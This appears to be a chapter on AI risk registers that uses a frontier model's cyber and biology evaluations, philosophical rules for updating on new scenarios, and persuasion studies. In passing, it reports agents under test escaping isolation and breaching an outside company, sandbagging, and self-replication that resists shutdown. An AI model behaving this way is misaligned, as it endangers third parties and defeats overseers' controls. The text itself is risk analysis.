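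Over the next three weeks OpenAI collected more evidence, some of it much more informative than the rest. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but the threshold concerns unknown vulnerabilities. A model that was merely "stronger" might also get a perfect score. If so, the result is about equally likely under "stronger" and "autonomous" and cannot distinguish between them.

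OpenAI was also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version Astra scored 39.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 per cent, by OpenAI's figures. The drop from 100 per cent could mean that answers had leaked, that the newer flaws were harder to exploit, or both. Astra's large lead over Sol is harder to dismiss. Astra also found and used two unreported vulnerabilities during the test.

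The expert-led tests were the most directly relevant to the threshold. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a single file. It also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Independent pieces of evidence can together change a probability quickly. If a second, independent test in the worked example gave a result with the same likelihoods as the first, the probability of "autonomous" would rise from 23 to 63 per cent. If the second test shared the first one's leaked answers, its result would barely change the probability. OpenAI's newer set of flaws and its expert tests were therefore more informative than another high score on a public benchmark would have been.

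On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the announcement leaves some doubt about whether it did. The written condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the published examples from expert testing are one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires that the model work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI says Astra works without a person guiding each step, which could allow some human help. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published, and if it was wrong, it erred on the side of caution. But outsiders cannot fully check its judgement that Astra met the threshold.

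The determination meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a task, and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

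OpenAI judged that these measures reduced the risk enough for release, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September, two days after the determination. This decision makes sense only if the register separates the probability that the model has the ability, which the August tests raised, from the probability of severe harm given the safeguards in place, which OpenAI considered low enough. If someone finds a reliable way around Astra's refusals, the second probability should rise even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

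### A disappointing result: the biology trial

Staff may also be tempted to lower a probability too far when a result is surprisingly weak. In Active Site's trial, for example, AI did not help more novices finish a set of virus-related laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of the trial's 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

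If the true rate with AI had been the 27 per cent the median forecaster expected, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. The forecasters were not certain of their figure, which makes the result less improbable, but the forecast still does badly on a check like Box's. Growing cells was easier than the researchers had anticipated, while assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder, which helps show where the forecast went wrong.

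The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. The forecasters were wrong about how many people would finish, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval and so cannot be ruled out.

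Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose staff had thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. The trial had a 64 per cent chance of finding no significant effect if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95 per cent chance if it made no difference. By Bayes' rule, finding no significant effect lowers the probability of a doubling from 50 to 40 per cent. The exact counts of four and five are somewhat stronger evidence and would lower it to about 30 per cent.

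Other results from the trial raise the estimate again. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Overall, 40 per cent is a reasonable probability for a doubling with the models the trial tested.

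For later models, the probability should move even less. Suppose staff think a later model has an even chance of helping novices about as much as the mid-2025 models did, and that if it doesn't, the trial is no evidence of how much it helps. The probability of a doubling then falls only from 50 to 45 per cent, and modest evidence of improvement could reverse that. Such evidence is plausible, because participants were held back partly by models recommending the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. They also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

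The trial also tested only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, which a trained biologist could do. A developer could therefore slightly lower its probability that a novice makes a virus with AI's help, but the trial is no reason to lower its probability that a trained scientist does.

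## Giving probability to a scenario that was not on the list

None of the three hacking hypotheses predicted that agents set up to work separately would pool their discoveries. Suppose staff now think of a fourth hypothesis that would have predicted this, that agents tend to cooperate whenever they can reach one another. Staff need to give it a probability before they can compare it with the others, and Bayes' rule cannot supply one.

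Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by a likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero however well it predicts the evidence. An unlisted hypothesis has no assigned prior, but if the probabilities of the listed hypotheses already add up to one, none is left for it, and the effect is the same.

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone considers a possibility for the first time. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) treats this as a change in the set of possibilities, whereas ordinary learning shifts probability within a fixed set.

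Someone whose probabilities add up to one over a list that leaves out a possibility can be willing to make a set of bets that could lose money and could never make any. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks a friend, Jan, is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They should be willing to pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, and to make the same bet on each of the other two. If Jan is any of the three, they break even. If Jan is a leftist, which had not occurred to them, they lose £3.

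### Adding a possibility and splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing what is on. The filmgoer assumes that the film will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which makes four combinations. If they then realize that it could be a drama, they have to add a possibility that none of the four included, which philosophers call expansion. If they realize instead that the language could be easy or difficult, they split each combination in two, which philosophers call refinement.

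The philosopher Richard Bradley holds that a refinement should not change the old probabilities. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, explains his view with a weather forecast. Someone gives a probability of 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather, and then realises that the weather could be either humid or dry. On Bradley's view, they should still give a total of 0.2 to cold and cloudy weather, divided in some way between humid and dry weather.

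OpenAI's staff could treat the July breach of Hugging Face as part of an existing scenario or as a new one. They could split the entry on lost oversight into one for a single agent that gets past its sandbox and another for many agents that do so together, or they could add an entry for attacks on other companies that begin inside OpenAI's own tests. Under Bradley's rule, splitting an entry leaves the total risk unchanged, while adding one raises it. Staff who say the scenario was already on the list may be right, but that choice keeps the total from rising, so they should have to show that the old figure allowed for it.

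### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for awareness growth, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Bradley later defended a version of it. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same when a new one appears. If A and B exclude each other and both had some probability, then:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

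Here P is the probability before awareness grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards.

Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and staff decide to give a new hypothesis 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old hypotheses, so staff multiply each probability by 0.8 and get 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The leading hypothesis is still twice as probable as the next. This calculation is Bayes' rule run backwards. If staff later rule out the new hypothesis, they divide the other probabilities by 0.8 and get back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

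The main argument for the rule is that finding a missing scenario is no reason to change the relative probabilities of those already listed. The rule also prevents a developer's staff from using an addition as an excuse to cut an inconvenient scenario's probability by a larger proportion than the rest.

But adding a scenario sometimes does change how the old ones compare. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you.

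Suppose, using invented numbers, that you had given 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to warm friendship, and you now give 0.5 to them planning a party together. The probabilities of the old explanations shrink in proportion, to 0.4 for an affair and 0.1 for a friendly visit with no party. But people who plan a party together are also warm friends, so the probability of warm friendship is now 0.6. An affair was four times as probable as warm friendship but is now less probable than it. This breaks the rule, though nothing about your reasoning looks irrational.

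This happens because the new possibility overlaps with one of the old possibilities but not the other. The objection is much weaker when the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones, as with the rival hypotheses above, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in that case. Karni and Vierø's own model adds only states that are incompatible with the old ones. Even so, an economic model by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxes the original rule so that a discovery can also eliminate old possibilities.

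Refinement can also change the old ratios. The filmgoer who thinks of language difficulty may recall that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so expect a film with easy language. If they associate easy language with thrillers, they will now think a thriller more likely than before. A defender of the rule could reply that the filmgoer should have worked this out earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer had most of the information they needed but had not yet thought of language difficulty, the idea that connected it.

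A developer's risk register with no entry for cooperation between agents would have had no obvious place to record the message board that one of OpenAI's teams noticed weeks before the breach. Once staff add the entry, they should review old observations, because some will now count as evidence and may also change other entries.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) keeps a restricted version of the rule. The ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if two conditions hold. First, A and B must each be as probable as before when the new scenario is set aside. Second, the new scenario must be irrelevant to the choice between A and B, either because it excludes both or because the ratio would be the same if it were true. For example, a tenant who realises that the landlord might sell the flat has no reason to change their view of whether the neighbours are noisy.

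Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that these conditions logically guarantee the conclusion, so the restricted rule gives no independent guidance on what to believe. Staff can still use it to ask, for each pair of old entries, whether the new entry is a reason to consider one more likely relative to the other. If nobody can explain why it would be, they should keep the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged.

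### The same numbers with different answers

Mahtani's two counterexamples are harder to deal with. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. The guest then realizes there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

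| | The singer in the shower | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities at the start | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| Broader description of the second possibility | A tenant, 0.5 | Tails, 0.5 |
| Newcomer | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Ratio that should stay the same | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |
| A reasonable result | Landlord ⅓, Bob ⅓, other tenant ⅓ | Heads ½, lion ¼, Stonehenge ¼ |

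If the guest keeps every ratio, the newcomer gets zero probability. The landlord and "a tenant" started equal and together cover every case, so each must stay at 0.5. Bob and the landlord also started equal, so Bob must stay at 0.5 too, which uses up all the probability for tenants. To give the newcomer any probability, the guest has to let one of the ratios change.

The natural choice is to let "a tenant" become more probable than the landlord, because there may now be two tenants. With the coin, the natural choice is instead to keep tails at 0.5 and move some of the lion's probability to Stonehenge. But the starting probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities are the same in both cases, so a formula that used only those would give the same answer for both and get at least one of them wrong.

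The 0.5 for tails came from the fairness of the coin, so it applied whatever picture was on that side, whereas the 0.5 for "a tenant" came from counting the people the guest knew about.

Suppose a developer's risk register gives a 2 per cent yearly chance of a severe cyberattack carried out with the model's help, and staff then think of a new way such an attack could happen. If they took the 2 per cent from the record of past attacks of every kind, it may already cover the new route, and they should divide it between the new route and the others. If they reached it by adding up the routes they had thought of, they should add the new route's probability to the total. Staff can tell which case applies only if the register records how they arrived at each figure.

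Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither had considered the possibility, so the difference in their surprise must come from something they already believed.

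A developer could use this idea by asking staff how they would have bet on a scenario if someone had suggested it a month earlier. Their answers would be weak evidence, because nobody recorded their views at the time. Mahtani also gives only a sketch of how these hidden attitudes should determine the new probabilities.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. People first revise the set of possibilities, working out which new ones correspond to which old ones. They then extend their probabilities to the new set. Roussos argues that reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like Mahtani's if it starts from the result of the first stage. He adds that people should match old possibilities to new ones conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning that the discovery has not affected.

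Staff should follow this order and rewrite the entries before they change the probabilities. In particular, they should decide whether "severe cyberattack" now means any such attack or only the kinds they previously had in mind. But most of the difficulty in Mahtani's examples now lies in making that choice, and Roussos's model, which he describes as partial, doesn't specify how to make it.

### Reserving probability for something else

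De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can already cope with awareness growth. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson holds that they must also give some probability to its being neither, because anyone who gives a probability to a claim has to give one to its opposite. An entry for "something not on this list" is called a catch-all.

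When the person learns about short stories, they split the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else again" and leave the entries for novels and poems unchanged. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, even when it looks like expansion.

With a catch-all for "something else", the earlier three hypotheses might start at 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, leaving 0.10 for the catch-all. If staff then think of a fourth hypothesis and give it 0.06, they take that from the catch-all, which falls to 0.04. The first three probabilities don't change, so their ratios stay the same without any special rule. From then on, staff can update all the entries by Bayes' rule.

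The usual objection is that nobody can say how probable a catch-all is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the problem one of "utter intractability". Part of the difficulty is the likelihood, which would be the average probability of the evidence under every hypothesis nobody has thought of, weighted by plausibility.

In the hacking example, the three hypotheses together gave the agents' cooperation a probability of only 0.0011. Suppose staff had reserved 5 per cent for a catch-all, "something else", and scaled the others down to fit. The catch-all's probability after the result would depend heavily on how likely cooperation was under it. If that likelihood is 0.0001, the catch-all falls to about 0.5 per cent. If it is 0.1, the catch-all rises to 83 per cent, and staff have no way to tell from the register which likelihood to use.

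De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a catch-all without being able to say what is in it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel. Physicists who know how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect that a theory nobody has written yet will replace the current ones. She also points out that named hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, because a person with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory".

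These replies show that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, which a developer could base on how often past results have surprised it. They help less with the likelihood, because a record of past surprises doesn't show how probable this particular result was under hypotheses nobody has described. Staff can still usually tell whether the catch-all's probability should rise or fall. It should rise if the test was sound and every listed hypothesis made the result nearly impossible. De Canson suggests that a range of probabilities may suit a catch-all better than a single figure, and a range is about as much as the evidence supports here. A developer should treat a rise in the catch-all's probability as a reason to look for a specific hypothesis, and should not rely on the exact value.

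Steele and Stefánsson have a deeper worry: the idea may not make sense. To define "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those they cannot describe. They do accept a more modest entry for people who expect their awareness to grow, which covers whatever those people suspect they have left out. A register needs only this modest entry. "A path from this model to a severe harm that we have not listed" is much narrower than all the ways the world might be, particularly when the framework defines severe harm in deaths and dollars.

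De Canson's argument is also about how to represent awareness growth, which she separates from what the new probabilities should be. If a register has a catch-all, staff can take the new scenario's probability from it, but they still have to decide how much to take. They also have to check whether the new scenario changes their view of the old entries, as the surprise party did.

### Why a risk register adds up differently

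In all the numerical examples so far, exactly one possibility on the list is true, so the probabilities add up to one, and adding a new possibility means lowering the probability of at least one other. But a risk register usually contains scenarios that can happen in the same year. For example, a model could help one group build a biological weapon and another carry out a cyberattack. The register's probabilities don't have to add up to one, so a developer may be able to add a scenario without lowering the probability of any other.

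Suppose a register has three independent scenarios with yearly risks of 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 96.53 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 3.47 per cent. Staff now add a fourth independent scenario with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The chance that none happens falls to 95.57 per cent, and the total risk rises to 4.43 per cent. A developer with a limit of 4 per cent would now exceed it, even though the estimates for the first three scenarios have not changed.

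Someone who treated these risks as rival hypotheses and applied reverse Bayesianism to them would miss this. They would reduce the old risks to about 1.43, 0.71 and 0.36 per cent to make room for the new one. The total would be 3.46 per cent, almost the same as before, and the developer would appear to be within its limit. But discovering one danger doesn't make the others less likely, so the reductions would have no basis.

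The philosophers' rules do give the right answer if staff apply them to combinations of scenarios. Three scenarios make eight combinations, from none happening to all three, and exactly one combination will be true of any given year. A fourth scenario splits each combination in two, depending on whether it also happens. Adding a scenario to a register is therefore a refinement, even if nobody had thought of that scenario before. Under Bradley's rule, the eight old combinations keep their probabilities, so the three old risks stay at 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent.

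The figure of 4.43 per cent is based on the assumption that the scenarios are independent. The total would stay at 3.47 per cent if the new scenario could happen only in years when another listed scenario also happened, and would rise to 4.47 per cent if it could happen only in years when none of the others did. The total would stay within the 4 per cent limit only if nearly half of the new scenario's risk fell in years when another listed scenario also happened. Staff who want to argue that an addition makes little difference should therefore have to give evidence that it overlaps with scenarios already on the list.

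Adding a new scenario can even raise the probability of an old one. Suppose staff had estimated the 2 per cent risk of a cyberattack on the assumption that oversight works. They then add a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing oversight, and think that the risk of an attack in such a year would be 20 per cent. The estimate for cyberattacks should rise to 2.18 per cent (99 per cent of 2 plus 1 per cent of 20), so in this case the ratios between the old entries should change.

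A register can also include a catch-all entry for unlisted scenarios. If the developer had reserved 0.5 per cent a year for this entry, its original total would have been 3.95 per cent, just within the limit. Adding the new scenario at 1 per cent would raise the total to 4.43 per cent even if staff used the whole reserve to cover it, and to 4.91 per cent if they kept the reserve at 0.5 per cent. Using up the reserve would be hard to justify, because a new scenario twice its size suggests that the reserve was too small to begin with.

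### How much the newcomer should get

None of these rules determines the probability of the new scenario. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that reverse Bayesianism alone does not fully determine the new probabilities. They add an assumption under which the rest of the distribution follows from the probabilities of the new events, but someone still has to supply those. They apply the result to setting safety regulation.

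Pettigrew took six arguments that philosophers use to defend Bayes' rule for new evidence and extended them to cases where people become aware of new possibilities. The arguments no longer agreed. Some placed no limit on the new probabilities, some placed a very weak one, and others required people to keep their old probabilities whenever they refine a possibility. One obstacle is that nobody can plan a response to each new idea they might have, because listing the ideas would mean already having had them.

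Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth often leaves people free to set their old probabilities aside, typically when they realise they would have chosen different ones had they known of the new possibility from the start. They can then choose new probabilities for the longer list and update them on all their evidence. Usually only a few probabilities need to be reconsidered. For example, learning that Jan might be a leftist is no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

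In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. They then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, and Pettigrew thinks they could reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of a quarter. That raises the probability that Jan is a liberal of either kind from a third to a half. This may be acceptable for someone who knows nothing else about Jan, but it would be a bad way to assign probabilities in a risk register, because a company's estimate of its risk should not depend on how finely it divides its list.

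A better procedure is to reassign the priors as if the new scenario had always been on the list. In the case of the cooperating agents, staff add cooperation as a fourth hypothesis and take the original three to describe agents that don't cooperate. They estimate the prior they would have given cooperation before the result, then scale down the other three so that all four sum to 1. They also judge that, if the cooperation hypothesis were true, the chance of seeing the agents pool their work would have been 0.5.

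| Prior for cooperation | Probability after the result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 82 per cent |

The posterior depends heavily on the prior, which staff are choosing after they have seen the result. The likelihood of 0.5 is also doubtful, because they invented the hypothesis to fit what they saw. They should show the whole range and then look for evidence that did not help suggest the hypothesis, such as results from a new test in which agents can reach one another but gain nothing by cooperating.

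How staff came up with a scenario may also affect what starting probability it should get. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, contrasts Kepler, who on one account built up a physical theory in stages by analogy, with people who arrive at a theory on a whim or by chance. She argues that how we accommodate a new theory should depend partly on where it came from. Bayesians don't generally treat finding a theory as part of rationality, so their framework may not fully explain how to do this. A scenario that staff worked out from a known weakness in their systems probably deserves a higher starting probability than one that came up in a brainstorming session, though its origin alone doesn't determine the number.

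Staff can often make the decision without an exact figure. In the register with a total of 3.47 per cent and a limit of 4, adding any independent scenario with a yearly risk above about 0.55 per cent takes the total over the limit. If one member of staff puts the new scenario at 1 per cent and another at 3, the developer is over its limit on either estimate.

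## Deciding whether a scenario enters or leaves the list

A developer needs a standard for adding scenarios to its safety framework and removing them, because staff can think of far more scenarios than they can build tests for. Agreeing on a new scenario's probability does not settle whether it belongs. OpenAI publishes five criteria for deciding this, which it drew partly from Meta's framework.

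### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible if staff can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown, because it thought its account of the danger was not developed enough.

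A risk is measurable if staff can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. Even an enormous danger can fail this criterion. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research tier in the same revision, explaining that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study the problem without it.

OpenAI considers a risk severe if it could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers smaller harms.

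A risk is net new if the outcome could not happen in the same form with the tools of 2021. "The same form" includes the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost, so an old crime can qualify if AI makes it much cheaper or lets a novice commit it.

Finally, the severe harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. This excludes slow harms that society could notice and correct.

The five criteria do not include the probability of harm. A scenario with a one-in-a-million chance each year could qualify, while one with a 1 per cent chance could fail because nobody has a test for it. A surprising result can therefore greatly raise a scenario's probability without changing its place in the framework. Its place changes only if the result reveals a path to severe harm, supplies a way to measure it, or shows that AI adds something new.

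OpenAI can make a capability a Research Category if it fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. The company promises to develop its account of the danger, work on tests and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists a "potential response" for each category in advance. For sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance in tests, staff would find a way to draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper bound. For nuclear and radiological risks, they would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. They would make autonomous replication a Tracked Category.

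Staff could act on OpenAI's response to sandbagging the day they found a problem. Its response to autonomous replication is much less useful, because OpenAI doesn't specify a test result that would trigger the promotion.

### An agent under test attacks an outside company

If staff propose this scenario after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, they should apply the criteria to the worst credible version of the scenario, because the criteria concern severe harm.

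An attack of this kind is clearly plausible, and OpenAI is not the only developer to have seen one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. But the path has to lead to severe harm. The July breach did not go that far, so staff would need to write out the remaining steps. For example, agents looking for test answers might break into a software supplier and alter code that hospitals install, causing many hospitals' systems to fail at once.

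The scenario is only partly measurable. Existing tests show whether a model can write exploits, and OpenAI's set of impossible tasks shows whether it goes beyond its authorised scope. Neither measures how much more agents can do when hundreds of them pool their work. A developer could build a test for this with imitation companies as targets, but it would have to rely on a sealed network to contain the agents, and the network failed in July.

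Whether the scenario is net new depends on how strictly staff read the criterion. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if the same "threat actor" could not have achieved it with older tools. On a literal reading, any harm by an autonomous agent counts as new, so the criterion cannot help staff choose among such harms. Under a stricter reading, agents must do something that human attackers could not do at a similar scale or cost. The scenario probably meets that standard too, because hundreds of agents joined the July attack without anyone recruiting or directing them.

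On the last criterion, the July breach was largely remediable, because a company can revoke stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, though it cannot make copied data secret again. The worst version of the scenario meets the criterion, because failures across many hospitals would injure patients before anyone could repair the software.

### Whether near misses should count

The harm in July was far below the severity threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Even a loss of $1 billion would have been at most half a per cent of that.

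The criterion requires only a plausible path to severe harm, so a developer can add a scenario to the list before that harm has occurred. OpenAI notes that new kinds of risk may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. A near miss should count as evidence about the path and its likelihood, but it does not show how severe the harm would be.

How much an incident should count depends on what limited the harm. If a planned safeguard stopped the agents, the incident is partly evidence that the safeguard works. In July, the isolation failed and the monitors were off. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were only trying to pass a test and because of whom they happened to attack, and a developer cannot rely on either happening again.

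Staff can turn this into a rough estimate by assigning a probability to each remaining step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one breach in 20 reaches a supplier with many critical customers, that in a fifth of those breaches agents alter something the customers depend on, and that in a fifth of those cases the failure spreads before anyone can stop it. One breach in 500 would then cause severe harm, so a developer that expects one breach a year faces a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, and one that expects four faces about 0.8 per cent.

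Anyone with enough imagination can present a small mishap as the first step of a catastrophe. Writing out the steps limits this danger, because colleagues can see which ones are supported by a test, an incident or an expert, and which are guesses. Here the first step has some support, since many organisations rely on Hugging Face, but the other steps still need more.

On balance, OpenAI should add the scenario to its Cybersecurity category, where it already tests for the hacking ability the scenario requires. Cooperation between agents should become a Research Category until somebody has a good test for it.

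### Persuasion: OpenAI drops it and Google DeepMind adds it

In 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion as a tracked risk alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework instead of moving it to the research tier.

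OpenAI gave three reasons: persuasion did not fit the criteria, many of the problems needed society-wide solutions such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from, and OpenAI had other ways to deal with the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these other ways as restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

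Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the only technical explanation he could find was the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm. Severity is another possible reason, because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence as the decision. The reason matters for any later review because, if persuasion failed on severity, evidence that its effects last for years would not be enough to return it to the list.

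Google DeepMind added the risk five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. They wrote that the threshold built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had also developed tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

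OpenAI adopted new criteria and concluded that persuasion did not meet them, while Google DeepMind had research it could turn into tests. Neither company said that a surprising result had prompted its decision.

They also seem to disagree about what counts as severe, which no experiment can settle. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars lost. Google DeepMind's announcement refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a figure. Many people would consider a stolen election a severe harm even if nobody died, but OpenAI's definition would count only the deaths, injuries or economic losses it led to.

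OpenAI has since listed the risk in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation because European rules require that category. But OpenAI sets no risk tiers for it and, unlike for the other three categories, does not say that it estimates the probability and severity of harm. The company calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

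### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published better evidence in June 2026. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

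The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for an average of eight hours of research. They and the other selected groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
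| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

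The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when a persuader gave them false information.

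In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude experiments. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and detected no effect from either kind of persuader.

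The participants were also paid volunteers who agreed to talk to a stranger, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters, and people may respond differently to someone they know. So although the experiments show that AI can beat skilled humans in a text conversation, they don't show that it can swing an election.

### What this evidence should do to each list

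The experiments are most relevant to whether persuasion can be measured. A developer can now compare its model with trained humans, using a control group and a follow-up months later. This is slow and expensive, but counting checkable claims could provide a cheap automated warning between full studies. Staff would need to validate that measure first, because it comes from experiments on attitudes, and earlier research by some of the same team found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

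The evidence also strengthens the case that the risk is net new. Skilled persuaders are scarce, but software that outperforms them can hold thousands of conversations at once, a much larger scale than anything available in 2021 allowed.

The experiments give a developer little reason to change its estimate of severity. A donation of a few pence is a much smaller outcome than thousands of deaths, and nobody has shown how a temporary change in opinion would cause deaths on that scale. A developer would need evidence about behaviour with more at stake, such as whether people follow medical advice during an epidemic.

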